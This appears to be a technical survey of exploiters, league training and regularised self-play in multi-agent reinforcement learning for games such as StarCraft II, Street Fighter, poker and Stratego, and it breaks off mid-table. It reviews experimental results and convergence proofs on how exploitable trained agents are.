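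The new league used a much wider range of units. Its main agents lost only one game in short series against three human players from the diamond and master ranks, which are below AlphaStar's grandmaster rank. But Han and colleagues found that the main agent could overfit to a strong exploiter. At one stage, a strong exploiter in the league was walling off its base and then making a quick air attack. The main agent began building anti-aircraft defences whenever an opponent built a wall, even before it had seen any aircraft, which worked against that exploiter but wasted resources against others.

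Huang and colleagues (2023) built ROA-Star, which directs its exploiters towards particular strategies. They extracted 193 strategies from human games, each including an opening sequence of buildings and units. At each reset, an exploiter has a 30% chance of starting as a copy of the main agent and refining one of that agent's most successful strategies, and a 50% chance of starting from the imitation network and learning a strategy that the main agent executes poorly. Otherwise, it is an ordinary AlphaStar exploiter. ROA-Star also trains agents to predict what the opponent is building and rewards them for useful scouting.

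The researchers trained ROA-Star and their own version of AlphaStar for ten days on the same hardware. They then played the two main agents against every player from both leagues.

| Main agent | Average win rate | Win rate against hardest opponent | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt AlphaStar | 70.2% | 1% | 0.22 |
| ROA-Star | 84.1% | 44% | 0.78 |

The rebuilt AlphaStar agent won 70% of its games on average, but almost none against its hardest opponent. It was therefore highly exploitable, although it had trained for much less time than the original. ROA-Star did much better, winning 44% of its games against its hardest opponent. Each pair played 100 games, so the lowest of several hundred results could easily be 44% by chance, even if no opponent was stronger than ROA-Star. But none of these opponents was a new exploiter trained against the frozen final agent,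 so ROA-Star could still have a serious weakness.

The new exploiters accounted for only part of the improvement. In shorter five-day runs, the main agent's lowest win rate against the other runs' main agents was 6% for the AlphaStar version, 21% with the new exploiters alone, 19% with the prediction and scouting changes alone, and 50% with both.

Huang and colleagues also tested repeated play against the same opponents, which AlphaStar's evaluation did not include. After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 games against each of three professional Protoss players. The players could study replays and change strategy between games, and their second session came a week after the first. ROA-Star drew two of the series 10–10 and won the other 12–8, for a total of 32 wins and 28 losses. With only 60 games, the 95% interval for its win rate is about 41% to 66%.

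The researchers took these results as a sign of robustness because no player found a strategy that won consistently. But ROA-Star led all three players early on and finished level with two of them, so it must have lost most of its later games against those two. The players may have been learning to exploit it, and it could have done worse in a longer series.

### Faster exploiters

An exploiter that gets a reward only at the end of a game learns slowly because it can't tell which moves helped. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, speed this up with the victim's own value estimates. Besides the ordinary reward, the exploiter receives

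−αγ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

Here, s′ is the victim's next state, and Q is the victim's estimate of its future reward from taking action a′ there. The discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards, and α sets the strength of the signal. The exploiter's move scores higher if it leaves the victim with a lower estimate. The method also subtracts a constant so that the exploiter can't collect positive rewards by prolonging the game.

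This signal is useful if the victim's estimates are roughly right. But if the victim overestimates its chances in a losing position, the extra reward discourages the exploiter from reaching it, even though the exploit may lie there. Bairamian and colleagues acknowledge that the changed reward may not preserve the best policy. They keep α small, at 0.01 in their largest experiment.

That experiment used one-on-one duels in the sword-fighting game *For Honor*. The main agent trained until it won 85% of its games against every stored opponent. A new exploiter then started from a random network and trained until it won 85% against the main agent, and the process repeated. In each of three 24-hour runs, 11 Minimax Exploiters reached the 85% target, more than with any other reward tested. After more than 100 hours, 16 Minimax Exploiters had reached it, compared with 13 ordinary exploiters.

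The best main agent from the Minimax runs won between 66% and 80% of its duels against the best main agents from the other runs. Bairamian and colleagues call it the most robust, but they base this on head-to-head results between four agents. The training record is better evidence about exploitability. Each time a main agent could beat all its known opponents, a new exploiter still learned to win 85% of games against it. Later exploiters seem to have taken longer, since the Minimax runs produced 11 in the first day but only 16 in over four days. The main agent may have become harder to exploit, although some of the extra time could have been spent waiting for it to reach its own target.

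### New exploiters against league agents

In Li and colleagues' *Street Fighter* experiments, both players controlled the same character. The league had four learning agents for each side of the screen: one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The other methods were PSRO, fictitious self-play and two that train a single learner on each side. All of them, and the new exploiters, used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives results for the highest-rated agent from each method, against exploiters that trained until they stopped improving.

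| Method | Training steps (left side) | Elo, left / right | New exploiter's win rate, left / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| League training | 647 million | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| PSRO | 176 million | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 million | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Two learners | 46 million | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two learners, one slower | 51 million | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
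| Training only against the game's built-in opponent | — | — | 99% / 99% |

"Left" and "right" refer to the side the victim plays on. The league agents had the highest rating on the left and nearly the highest on the right, but they were about as exploitable as the other agents. If draws are rare, an exploiter win rate of 94% corresponds to an exploitability of about 0.88, where 1 is the maximum. Most differences between the multi-agent methods are within a few percentage points, similar to the spread across the three training runs. Li and colleagues conclude that none of the methods came close to a Nash equilibrium.

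The results inside the league showed little sign of this. At one stage of training, the left-side main agent had a high win rate against every right-side agent in the league except the current main agent. The league's exploiters missed weaknesses that a new exploiter could find with enough training.

One possible explanation is scale. According to Huang and colleagues, AlphaStar's main agents each trained for about 190 billion steps, roughly 300 times as many as the whole left side of this league. Steps in the two games aren't equivalent, but AlphaStar's exploiters had far more time to find weaknesses, and its main agents had far more time to fix them. Still, league training used about 14 times as many steps as the simplest method tested here, and the resulting agents were not clearly less exploitable.

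The *Street Fighter* agents also learned from images of the screen, while AlphaStar received lists of units and their properties. Learning from pixels is harder, which may have left the agents weak in general. The game's built-in opponent had an Elo of 1395 on the left and 1541 on the right, higher than most of the trained agents. But the new exploiters also learned from pixels and still found weaknesses that let them win.

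AlphaStar also had human games to learn from, while the *Street Fighter* agents had none and started from a policy trained against the built-in opponent. Human data made a large difference in AlphaStar's simplified setting, where training without it gave an Elo of 149, compared with 1540 for the standard version and 418 for *StarCraft II*'s "very easy" built-in opponent. Because of such differences, the *Street Fighter* result doesn't establish how exploitable AlphaStar was, but it is strong evidence that a league does not guarantee robustness. The success of human players against the *Street Fighter* agents also shows that some of their weaknesses were easy to find.

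### Tests since 2025

Newer tests have not overturned this result. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) tested PFSP without dedicated exploiters in a simple fighting game where agents receive 85 numbers instead of images. The PFSP agents won on average against agents from every other method, but they were not significantly harder for new exploiters to beat than agents trained by ordinary self-play with PPO. Agents trained with another method, EMAgnet, also beat the ordinary PPO agents in direct matches, yet exploiters beat them most consistently.

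These exploiters may have missed some weaknesses too. One special attack requires an agent to hold the attack button for 15 consecutive decisions and then choose a direction. Random play does this about once in 100,000 attempts, and the trained agents almost never used it. The exploiters learned with the same PPO settings, so they were unlikely to discover exploits that depend on this attack.

Agents can also struggle without facing an exploiter. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) trained agents for competitive *Pokémon* from structured game data, using self-play, fictitious play and double oracle, but not a full league. Some of its methods started by imitating human games. Agents that trained and played with a single team could beat a professional player, but the best method in that setting struggled as the number of teams grew. This result concerns how well one policy copes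 with many teams, not how exploitable it is.

*Learning to Contest* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a six-agent game about sharing resources. The group trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters, a method similar to PSRO. Exploitability was measured as 1 for a fair outcome and 6 for an unprotected group. It fell to between 1.20 and 1.51 after training against the pool, compared with 1.90 to 2.24 after training against one fixed adversary. However, these figures come from a learned exploiter that the group could deter. When competition for resources was high, an adversary that claimed them every time took more than the learned exploiter did.

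## What is proved about training against an exploiter

A league trains many agents at once, and no theorem covers where they end up. Researchers have proved convergence for a simpler arrangement with one main agent and one exploiter. The exploiter finds a best response to the main agent's current policy, the main agent makes a small change that improves its result against that response, and the two steps repeat. In this way the main agent raises its worst-case value,

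w(π₁) = min over π₂ of J(π₁, π₂).

No policy π₁ for the main agent has a worst-case value w(π₁) above v, the value of the game, and an equilibrium policy achieves v. The difference v − w(π₁) is how much more a perfect exploiter gains against π₁ than against an equilibrium policy.

### Exploitability descent

In matching pennies, two players that each follow their own gradient spiral away from equilibrium. Replacing the second player with an exact exploiter prevents this. If the first player chooses heads with probability p, the exploiter always chooses tails when p is above ½ and heads when p is below ½. The first player's return is therefore −|2p − 1|, which peaks at p = ½ and has a slope of magnitude 2 on either side. With a step size of 0.04, p moves by 0.08 each round, from 0.70 to 0.62, 0.54 and 0.46, then alternates between the last two values. Both give a return 0.08 below the maximum,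 and smaller steps reduce this gap. The current policy itself approaches equilibrium, so there is no need to average policies across rounds.

Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*. In each round, the algorithm computes a best response to each player's policy, then shifts that player's action probabilities in the direction that raises its return against that response. For games in which the players see the state, Lockhart and colleagues prove that the gradient against a best response is also a gradient of the worst-case value w, in a generalised sense that allows for kinks like the one at p = ½. The main agent can therefore treat the exploiter as fixed while it takes a step. This also holds for neural networks, but following the gradient generally leads only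 to a local maximum of w. They show that a local maximum is an equilibrium policy if the policy is a table and every state keeps some chance of being visited.

For games with hidden information, the proof uses regret. Let βᵗ be an exact best response to π₁ᵗ, so that J(π₁ᵗ, βᵗ) = w(π₁ᵗ). An equilibrium policy would have earned at least v in every round. If the main agent's regret after T rounds is R, then

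Σ w(π₁ᵗ) ≥ Tv − R.

The worst-case values therefore average at least v − R/T, so the policy from the best round has a worst-case value at least that high. This policy is easy to find because the algorithm already computes every policy's worst-case value. The guarantee applies to a policy from a single round, though not necessarily the last, whereas the guarantees for CFR and fictitious play apply only to the average policy.

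Regret grows as √T if the algorithm uses counterfactual values, as CFR does, with suitable step sizes. Like CFR's bound, this one is very loose. For Leduc poker, it allows a loss of about 6,000 chips after 100,000 rounds, although a player can lose at most 13 in a game. Lockhart and colleagues originally claimed convergence with ordinary action values too, but withdrew the claim because computing those values means dividing by the probability that the opponent plays towards an information set. That probability is zero if the best response avoids the set.

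A third version has no finite-time bound. In tests on four small games, it converged about as fast as CFR and fictitious play when it used tables. With neural networks and the best settings from a search, it reached lower exploitability than any of the tabular methods in two of the games. But it still computed exact best responses and updated the network on every state of the game, which is impossible in large games.

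### Using an exploiter to explore

Exploitability descent assumes a known game. In *The Power of Exploiter*, Jin, Liu and Yu (2021) prove a result for agents that must learn the rules and rewards by playing. Both players see the state and choose actions simultaneously. Each game lasts H steps, with a total reward between 0 and 1.

The algorithm works with a class of candidate value functions. Each one predicts the main agent's future reward for every state and pair of actions. At any state, these predictions form a small payoff table like that of rock-paper-scissors, and solving the table gives the main agent's action probabilities. Each round has four steps:

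1. Among the candidates that fit the data so far, pick the one that promises the main agent the highest equilibrium value, and play the policy it implies. This value is the upper estimate.
2. Let the exploiter search the candidates that fit the same data when the main agent plays this policy. It picks the one that predicts the worst result for the main agent and plays the best response under it. This result is the lower estimate.
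3. Stop if the two estimates are close enough. Otherwise, play the two policies against each other.
4. Add the new data and discard the candidates that no longer fit.

With high probability, the upper estimate is at least v and the lower estimate is at most w(π₁), so the main agent's shortfall is at most the difference between them. If the difference is large, some prediction about the games this pair will play is wrong, and playing them yields data that corrects it. A weak opponent would not lead play to the states where the main agent's errors matter. Jin, Liu and Yu prove that the main agent can still learn to do well against any opponent it meets, but they point out that it cannot learn an equilibrium policy from games against a very weak opponent.

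The number of games needed depends on a quantity d, the multi-agent Bellman–Eluder dimension. Roughly, d counts how many times a new kind of game can expose an error that all the earlier games missed. In a game small enough to store as a table, d is at most about the number of combinations of a state and two actions. If the value functions are weighted sums of a fixed set of features, it is about the number of features, however many states there are. To come within ε of the equilibrium value, the algorithm needs a number of games of order

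H²d/ε² × log(size of the function classes),

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. With H = 100, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the first factor is a billion.

The theorem assumes that the function class contains the equilibrium value function and the value function of every policy the algorithm might play when the opponent best-responds to it. It also assumes that a second class contains the result of updating any candidate function by one step of look-ahead. If these assumptions hold only approximately, the final policy may fall short by an extra amount of order H√d times the approximation error. In the example above, H√d is about 3,000, so an error of 0.001 makes the guarantee meaningless on a scale from 0 to 1.

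The theorem also bounds the number of games but not the computation. Steps 1 and 2 require searching an entire class of functions under constraints, and Jin, Liu and Yu know of no efficient way to do this in general, even with a single agent.

### Nash-DQN and its exploiter

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* extends the idea to neural networks. An ordinary deep Q-network uses the highest action estimate in the next state as that state's value. Nash-DQN instead predicts a value for every pair of actions, solves the resulting payoff table, and uses its equilibrium value. Nash-DQN-Exploiter adds a second network that estimates how the main agent would do against a best response, and this network chooses the opponent's actions during training. The main network's update rule stays the same, so the exploiter affects only its training data. Both methods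 explore by sometimes choosing random actions. The paper's convergence theorem covers tabular versions with optimistic exploration, not the networks.

The researchers first used two randomly generated games with known solutions, one with three states and three actions per player and the other with six of each. They trained each agent for 50,000 games, froze it, and trained a new DQN exploiter against it for 30,000 games. The table shows the exploiter's winnings minus the value of the game to the exploiter's side, which is 0.29 in the first game and 0.13 in the second.

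| Victim | Smaller game | Larger game |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| Fictitious self-play | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Neural fictitious self-play | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| PSRO | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Nash-DQN | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Nash-DQN-Exploiter | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Exact equilibrium | −0.03 | −0.09 |

A best response would score zero in the last row, so the exploiter fell short of one by 0.03 and 0.09 even in these tiny games. The two new methods did clearly better than self-play, but these shortfalls are too large to tell which of the two is better.

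The second test used five two-player Atari games and a volleyball game, each cut to 300 steps. The exploiters trained for 10,000 episodes. All six games are symmetric, so a positive score for the exploiter proves that the agent has a weakness. The table gives the result for each method's best agent.

| Game | Best of the four older methods | Nash-DQN | Nash-DQN-Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Slime Volley* | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
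| *Boxing* | 27.63 | −74.57 | 36.92 |
| *Double Dunk* | 2.61 | −0.25 | 1.76 |
| *Pong* | 3.59 | −1.72 | 0.43 |
| *Tennis* | 2.87 | −0.35 | 1.88 |
| *Surround* | 1.32 | 1.03 | 1.33 |

Nash-DQN had the lowest score in every game except *Slime Volley*. Adding the exploiter made the result worse in the other five games, so these experiments are weak evidence that an exploiter improves exploration in practice. The gains seem to come from solving for an equilibrium at every state, which takes a lot of computation because the agent has to do it during play as well as in training.

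The exploiter in *Boxing* scored −74.57, but a best response in a symmetric game earns at least 0. This exploiter therefore fell at least 74 points short of a best response, and its score reflects its own weakness more than the victim's strength. When the researchers trained exploiters five times as long in five of the games, the agents remained hard to exploit in all but *Double Dunk*.

### An exploiter that learns faster

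Training an exploiter to convergence before every update of the main agent takes a lot of computation. Timescale separation needs less. Both agents learn all the time, but the exploiter takes much larger steps. The main agent then changes slowly enough that the exploiter's policy stays close to a best response.

Suppose both players in matching pennies follow their gradients, keeping their probabilities between 0 and 1, with step sizes of 0.001 for the main agent and 0.1 for the exploiter. If p starts at 0.7, the exploiter moves to "always tails" within a few rounds, and p falls towards ½. The exploiter then keeps swinging between always heads and always tails, but p stays between about 0.45 and 0.55, so the main agent's shortfall is never much above 0.1. For small steps, this limit is about the square root of the ratio of the main agent's step size to the exploiter's. A ratio of 1 to 10,000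 lowers the limit to 0.01, while equal step sizes allow p to move across its full range.

*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) proves that training against an exploiter works in a broad class of games with a visible state. The attacker in the proof controls the opponent at each step with a fixed probability and otherwise leaves it to play normally. An attacker with a probability of 1 is an ordinary exploiter. At lower probabilities, the guarantee covers only attackers with that degree of control.

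For tabular policies, the theorem guarantees that the victim's worst-case value, averaged over all the policies in the run, is within δ of the best possible. The method outputs one of these policies at random, so its output meets this bound on average. If the attacker plays an exact best response in each round, the number of rounds grows as 1/δ², multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the game. If the victim and attacker instead learn at different rates, the number grows as some higher power of 1/δ, and the proof uses step sizes proportional to δ⁸ for the victim and δ⁴ for the attacker. For δ = 0.1, ignoring constants, the attacker's step size is 10,000 times the victim's.

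The bound also depends on a mismatch coefficient, which compares how often play visits each state with how often games start there. If every game starts from the same position, as in chess, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. Training can avoid this by starting games from many different positions.

In Kuhn poker, a small card game, Liu and colleagues got the lowest exploitability by training against an exact best response, and came close to it with an attacker that learned fast enough. The theorem does not strictly apply to this game because the cards are hidden. They also trained networks for RoboSumo, a simulated wrestling game between robots. The victim's results oscillated when it and the attacker had equal learning rates, but soon settled when the rates were different. New attackers won less against victims trained with different rates than against victims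 trained with equal rates, self-play or fictitious play. Liu and colleagues report these results only as graphs, and the attackers may have missed better exploits.

### PATROL's lower bound

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) present *PATROL* as the first provable defence against exploiters in two-player games. It keeps a small population of policies for each side and, in every round, trains each policy with PPO against the stored opponent that does best against it. The claimed lower bound on performance is the value of the game, up to an estimation error. This bound can be a low win rate. In *You Shall Not Pass*, where one simulated robot tries to run past another, PATROL's first player won only 24% of games against PATROL's second player.

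PATROL's proof assumes a smooth value function, suitable learning rates and a population large enough that the strongest stored opponent is a true best response. Finding a true best response is what makes the problem hard, and the experiments used only two policies per side. The proof also has a gap. Guo and colleagues derive an inequality for two successive policies, then apply it to the current policy and the equilibrium, which may be far apart. The inequality would still hold if the value function were concave in the first player's policy and convex in the second's, but the theorem is meant to cover games where it is neither. PATROL's guarantee is therefore much weaker than the others described here.

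PATROL did better than self-play in experiments. It found the equilibrium in all seven toy games. In five of six larger games, new exploiters won less against PATROL agents than against self-play agents, with no clear difference in the sixth, though PATROL took about 1.8 times as long to train in these games. On average, the new exploiters also won less against PATROL agents than the agents' training opponents did. Guo and colleagues take this as confirmation of the lower bound. But an exploiter could have matched the training opponent by copying it, so these exploiters were not best responses, and the agents' worst-case performance is lower than their results against these exploiters.

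### Where deep training departs from the theorems

| Result | Games | Policies covered | Policy with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability descent, counterfactual values | Finite, hidden information | Tabular | Best one found during training |
| *The Power of Exploiter* | State visible | Those derived from a suitable class of value functions | The one in use when the estimates meet |
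| Nash-DQN's theorem | State visible | Tabular, with optimistic exploration | Final output |
| Timescale separation | State visible, varied starting positions | Tabular | One drawn at random from the run |
| PATROL | State visible, smooth values | Any, if the population contains best responses | Final pair |

Ordinary deep reinforcement learning breaks four of the assumptions behind these results:

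- The value functions in the proof must belong to the class that the agent can represent. Nobody can check this for a neural network in a large game, because the values in question are unknown.
- Optimisation must find a global optimum. Jin, Liu and Yu's algorithm searches the whole class, and the tabular proofs rule out bad local optima. Gradient training of a network does neither.
- Exploration must reach every situation that matters. If an exploit takes 20 particular moves and there are four options each time, random play finds it about once in a trillion attempts.
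- The exploiter must be close to a best response. If each response falls at most ε short, the regret argument still guarantees a worst-case value of v − R/T − ε, but as in PSRO, ε is unknown for a neural network.

The exploiter's error is a particular problem because the same weakness can distort both training and testing. Suppose the main agent chooses between fortifying its base and expanding. The exploiter controls two units, each of which can hold or rush, and its network sets each unit's probability of rushing separately. The table gives the exploiter's payoffs.

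| Exploiter's units | Main agent fortifies | Main agent expands |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 0 | −0.2 |
| One rushes | −1 | −1 |
| Both rush | 0 | +1 |

The value of the game is 0, and the main agent guarantees it by always fortifying. Suppose each unit starts by rushing 10% of the time. A unit that rushes is then usually alone and loses, so the gradient lowers both units' probabilities of rushing to zero, whatever the main agent does. The exploiter is then at a local optimum, because neither unit can improve the result by changing its strategy alone.

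Against two units that hold, expanding is better than fortifying, so the main agent learns to expand every time.

| How often the main agent expands | Trained exploiter wins | Best response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Always | −0.2 | 1 |

The measured result improves throughout training while the true worst case gets steadily worse. A new exploiter that starts in the same way also scores −0.2 against the final agent. Someone who knows that the game's value is 0 can tell from this score that the exploiter has failed, as in *Boxing*, but if the value is unknown, the agent looks robust. Against the agent that always expands, each unit learns to rush only if the other already rushes more than about 29% of the time. An exploiter whose units start out rushing half the time therefore finds the joint attack and wins every game.

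## Self-play with regularised policy gradients

A weakness that an exploiter misses can go uncorrected in training and undetected in testing. Regularised self-play trains without an exploiter. Each agent plays only against the current policy, as in ordinary self-play, but is penalised for moving away from a reference policy. A strong enough penalty stops the policies from cycling, so the convergence guarantee can apply to the last policy instead of an average over training. The policies then converge to the equilibrium of a slightly different game, whose payoffs include the penalty, so some exploitability usually remains in the original game.

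### How a penalty stops the cycling

In matching pennies, two players who follow their own gradients spiral away from equilibrium. Suppose each player now also pays twice the squared distance between its probability of heads and a reference value. The first player maximises

(2p − 1)(2q − 1) − 2(p − p_ref)²,

and the second maximises −(2p − 1)(2q − 1) − 2(q − q_ref)². With the same step size as before, 1/8, the updates become

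p ← p + ½(q − ½) − ½(p − p_ref)  and  q ← q − ½(p − ½) − ½(q − q_ref).

If the players start at p = 0.7 and q = 0.5 and use these values as their references, the next pairs are (0.70, 0.40), (0.65, 0.35), (0.60, 0.35) and (0.575, 0.375). They converge to (0.6, 0.4), and the squared distance from that point halves at every step. Without the penalty, the squared distance from equilibrium grew by a factor of 1.25 at every step.

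At (0.6, 0.4), neither player can gain by deviating when the penalties are included, but in the original game an opponent can win 0.2 per game from either player. Exploitability, the average of these two amounts, is still 0.2, because at the start an opponent could win 0.4 from the first player and nothing from the second. The players can fix this by making (0.6, 0.4) their new reference and learning again. The table shows this step repeated.

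| Reference (p, q) | Players settle at | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.50, 0.40 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.45, 0.50 | 0.475, 0.525 | 0.05 |
| 0.475, 0.525 | 0.50, 0.525 | 0.025 |

Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), the algorithm behind DeepMind's *Stratego* program DeepNash, follows this pattern. It builds the penalty into the reward, so a player loses reward for choosing an action more often than its reference policy does. The opponent gains the same amount, which keeps the game zero-sum. Once the policies converge, they become the new reference policies.

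### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, put the penalty into the policy update instead. Their method is magnetic mirror descent (MMD). Let π_t be a player's current policy and q_t(a) the average return from action a against the opponent's current policy. The next policy is the π that maximises

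Σ π(a) q_t(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For policies π and ρ, KL(π, ρ) is the sum of π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)) over all actions a, and it is zero only when the policies are identical.

- The sum Σ π(a) q_t(a) is the expected return, which favours actions that do well against the current opponent.
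- The term α KL(π, ρ) pulls the policy towards a reference policy ρ, called the magnet. The temperature α sets the strength of the pull.
- The term (1/η) KL(π, π_t) keeps the new policy close to the current one. A larger step size η allows bigger changes.

The maximisation has an exact solution:

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ [π_t(a) × ρ(a)^(αη) × e^(η q_t(a))]^(1/(1+αη)).

Setting α to zero removes the magnet and leaves multiplicative weights, which moves away from any equilibrium that uses all the actions. The cycling therefore stops because of the pull towards the magnet, not because each update is kept small.

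Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors play rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. Rock then earns −0.1 on average, paper 0.3 and scissors −0.2. With η = 1 and no magnet, the next policy is 44% rock, 40% paper and 16% scissors. With a uniform magnet and a high temperature of 0.5, it is 41% rock, 38% paper and 21% scissors. Scissors becomes slightly more common although it earns the least, because the magnet pulls every probability towards one third.

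Sokota and colleagues prove that in a one-shot zero-sum game, two players using this update converge to a single regularised equilibrium if η is at most α/L², where L is the size of the largest payoff. The KL divergence from that equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηα each round. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and α = 0.05, the largest permitted step size is 0.05, which guarantees that the divergence halves at least every 280 rounds or so. Weakening the penalty to α = 0.005 brings the limit closer to a Nash equilibrium but raises the guaranteed halving time to about 28,000 rounds.

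For games with hidden information, the theorem covers a version of the update that works on the sequence form, the compact description used to compute exact exploitability. Deep reinforcement learning uses a simpler version that applies the update separately in each situation. The theorem does not cover that version, but the simpler version also converged in the paper's small test games, at a speed competitive with CFR.

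### How exploitable the regularised equilibrium is

At the regularised equilibrium, each player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to ρ(a) e^(q(a)/α). With a uniform magnet, this is a quantal response equilibrium, which economists introduced to describe players who make mistakes, but make serious ones less often. At a temperature α of 0.05, an action that earns 0.1 less than the best one is about 14% as likely as the best. At 0.01, it is about 0.005% as likely.

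A short argument limits what a player can gain by deviating. Let π* be one player's policy at the regularised equilibrium, b a best response in the original game, q the action values against the opponent's equilibrium policy, and u the uniform magnet over n actions. Since π* maximises the penalised return,

Σ π*(a) q(a) − α KL(π*, u) ≥ Σ b(a) q(a) − α KL(b, u).

Rearranging gives

Σ b(a) q(a) − Σ π*(a) q(a) ≤ α [KL(b, u) − KL(π*, u)] ≤ α log n.

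The last step holds because the divergence from a uniform policy over n actions is between 0 and log n. With α = 0.05 and three actions, neither player can gain more than 0.05 × log 3, or about 0.055 per game. Exploitability is the average of the two players' gains, so it has the same upper bound.

Longer games have a weaker guarantee, because a deviating player can collect up to α log n at each decision. With five decisions and nine actions each, the upper bound on exploitability at α = 0.05 is about 0.55, which is more than half of the maximum when payoffs run from −1 to 1. Actual exploitability may be much lower.

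Lowering α lowers the limit on exploitability. In a one-shot game, the players can run MMD until they are close to the regularised equilibrium, halve α, and continue. Each halving also halves the limit, but the guaranteed convergence then takes about four times as many rounds. This argument requires each stage to come close to its equilibrium before the next begins, but deep-learning systems usually lower α gradually while the policy is still changing. *NashDreamer* (2026), which uses both R-NaD and MMD, reports that no convergence proof is known for MMD with a falling temperature or a changing magnet. R-NaD, in its exact form, does have a convergence proof with a changing reference.

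### A proof for policy gradients with hidden information

CFR and the version of MMD with a theorem use counterfactual values, which multiply an action's return by the probability that chance and the opponent lead play to that point. To estimate these values from sampled games, an agent must divide by its own probability of reaching that point. If it reaches a position once in 10,000 games, it multiplies the result of that game by 10,000, so one lucky win can outweigh all the other results. Neural networks learn poorly from such noisy estimates. Some forms of CFR avoid the division by exploring many branches of the game tree in each round, but in *Stratego* that would mean visiting more than 10²⁰⁰ information sets, compared with at most 4,000 in a single game.

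Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, prove the first convergence result for a policy gradient method that avoids both problems. Policy gradient methods directly adjust a policy to raise its return, using games it has played. The algorithm, QFR, weights each action's return by the probability that chance and both players reach the position. Sampled games provide this weighting without any division because common positions appear more often. QFR weights the penalty in the same way.

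The proof also requires every action to keep a small minimum probability, so that play can reach every information set. Agents must also learn early decisions more slowly than later ones, so that an agent learning a late decision does not face a situation that keeps changing.

With step sizes proportional to 1/√T, the distances between the policies and the regularised equilibrium add up to at most order √T over T rounds, with high probability and ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average distance is at most order 1/√T. The smallest distance cannot exceed the average, so at least one policy from the run is that close, which is called best-iterate convergence. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the best policy might come from round 6,000, and the last one could be much further from the equilibrium. Last-iterate convergence would guarantee that the final policy is also close.

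Liu and colleagues suggest finding the best policy by measuring exploitability regularly during training, which is possible only if the game is small enough. In a larger game, a policy drawn at random from the training run would also be close to the regularised equilibrium on average, but a deployed system normally uses the last policy. The regularised equilibrium's exploitability in the original game is at most a constant times the penalty's strength.

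In tests on four small games, each repeated 100 times, QFR beat MMD and versions of CFR that learn from sampled games. Its only loss was in Liar's Dice, where its duality gap was 0.174, compared with 0.167 for another algorithm. The tests used the same learning rate for every decision, which the theorem does not allow, so the results are stronger evidence for the method than for the proof.

No comparable theorem covers neural networks. The proof gives each information set its own probabilities and its own learning rate. A network uses the same parameters for all decisions, so an update to a late decision also changes early ones. The proof also requires return estimates that are correct on average, while networks often use learned value estimates that contain errors. Liu and colleagues leave open how to combine a convergence guarantee with good performance in large games.

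### Seven thousand runs with exact exploitability

MMD resembles methods already used in deep reinforcement learning. Penalising divergence from a uniform magnet is the same as rewarding the policy's entropy, or randomness, because the divergence equals log n minus the entropy, where n is the number of actions. PPO, which many of the experiments described earlier used, usually includes such an entropy bonus. It also limits the size of each update by ignoring any further gain once an action's probability has changed by more than a set ratio. Rudolph and colleagues therefore proposed that PPO and similar methods, if properly tuned, would do at least as well as deep-learning methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR.

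They compared seven algorithms. Three were general policy gradient methods: PPO, MMD and phasic policy gradient (PPG), a variant of PPO that trains its value estimates in separate phases. The other four were R-NaD, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) to represent fictitious play, PSRO to represent double oracle, and ESCHER to represent CFR. The five games were Liar's Dice, Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe (noughts and crosses with hidden moves) and 3×3 Dark Hex, plus "abrupt" versions of the last two, in which a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn instead of choosing again.

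In the tuning stage, each algorithm played each game with 50 combinations of settings and three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 5,250 runs. Most settings ranged from an eighth of their default value to eight times it. In the evaluation stage, the five best combinations for each algorithm and game were run again with ten new seeds to avoid selection bias, adding 1,750 runs. Every run lasted 10 million steps, every network had three layers of 512 units, and the experiment took over 345,000 hours of processor time.

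PPO, PPG and MMD did about equally well, and none of the four specialised methods outperformed them. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game, and PSRO was uncompetitive in most. Direct matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking.

The paper reports most of its exploitability results only in graphs, but it gives some numbers for the four board games. The table also includes three exact methods, which store the whole policy in a lookup table and ran for 512 iterations. The PSRO columns show the 10th percentile and the median over 50 combinations of settings.

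| Game | Exact fictitious play | Exact CFR | Exact discounted CFR | PSRO, 10th percentile | PSRO, median | MMD (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.0004 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0004 | 0.80 | 0.99 | — |
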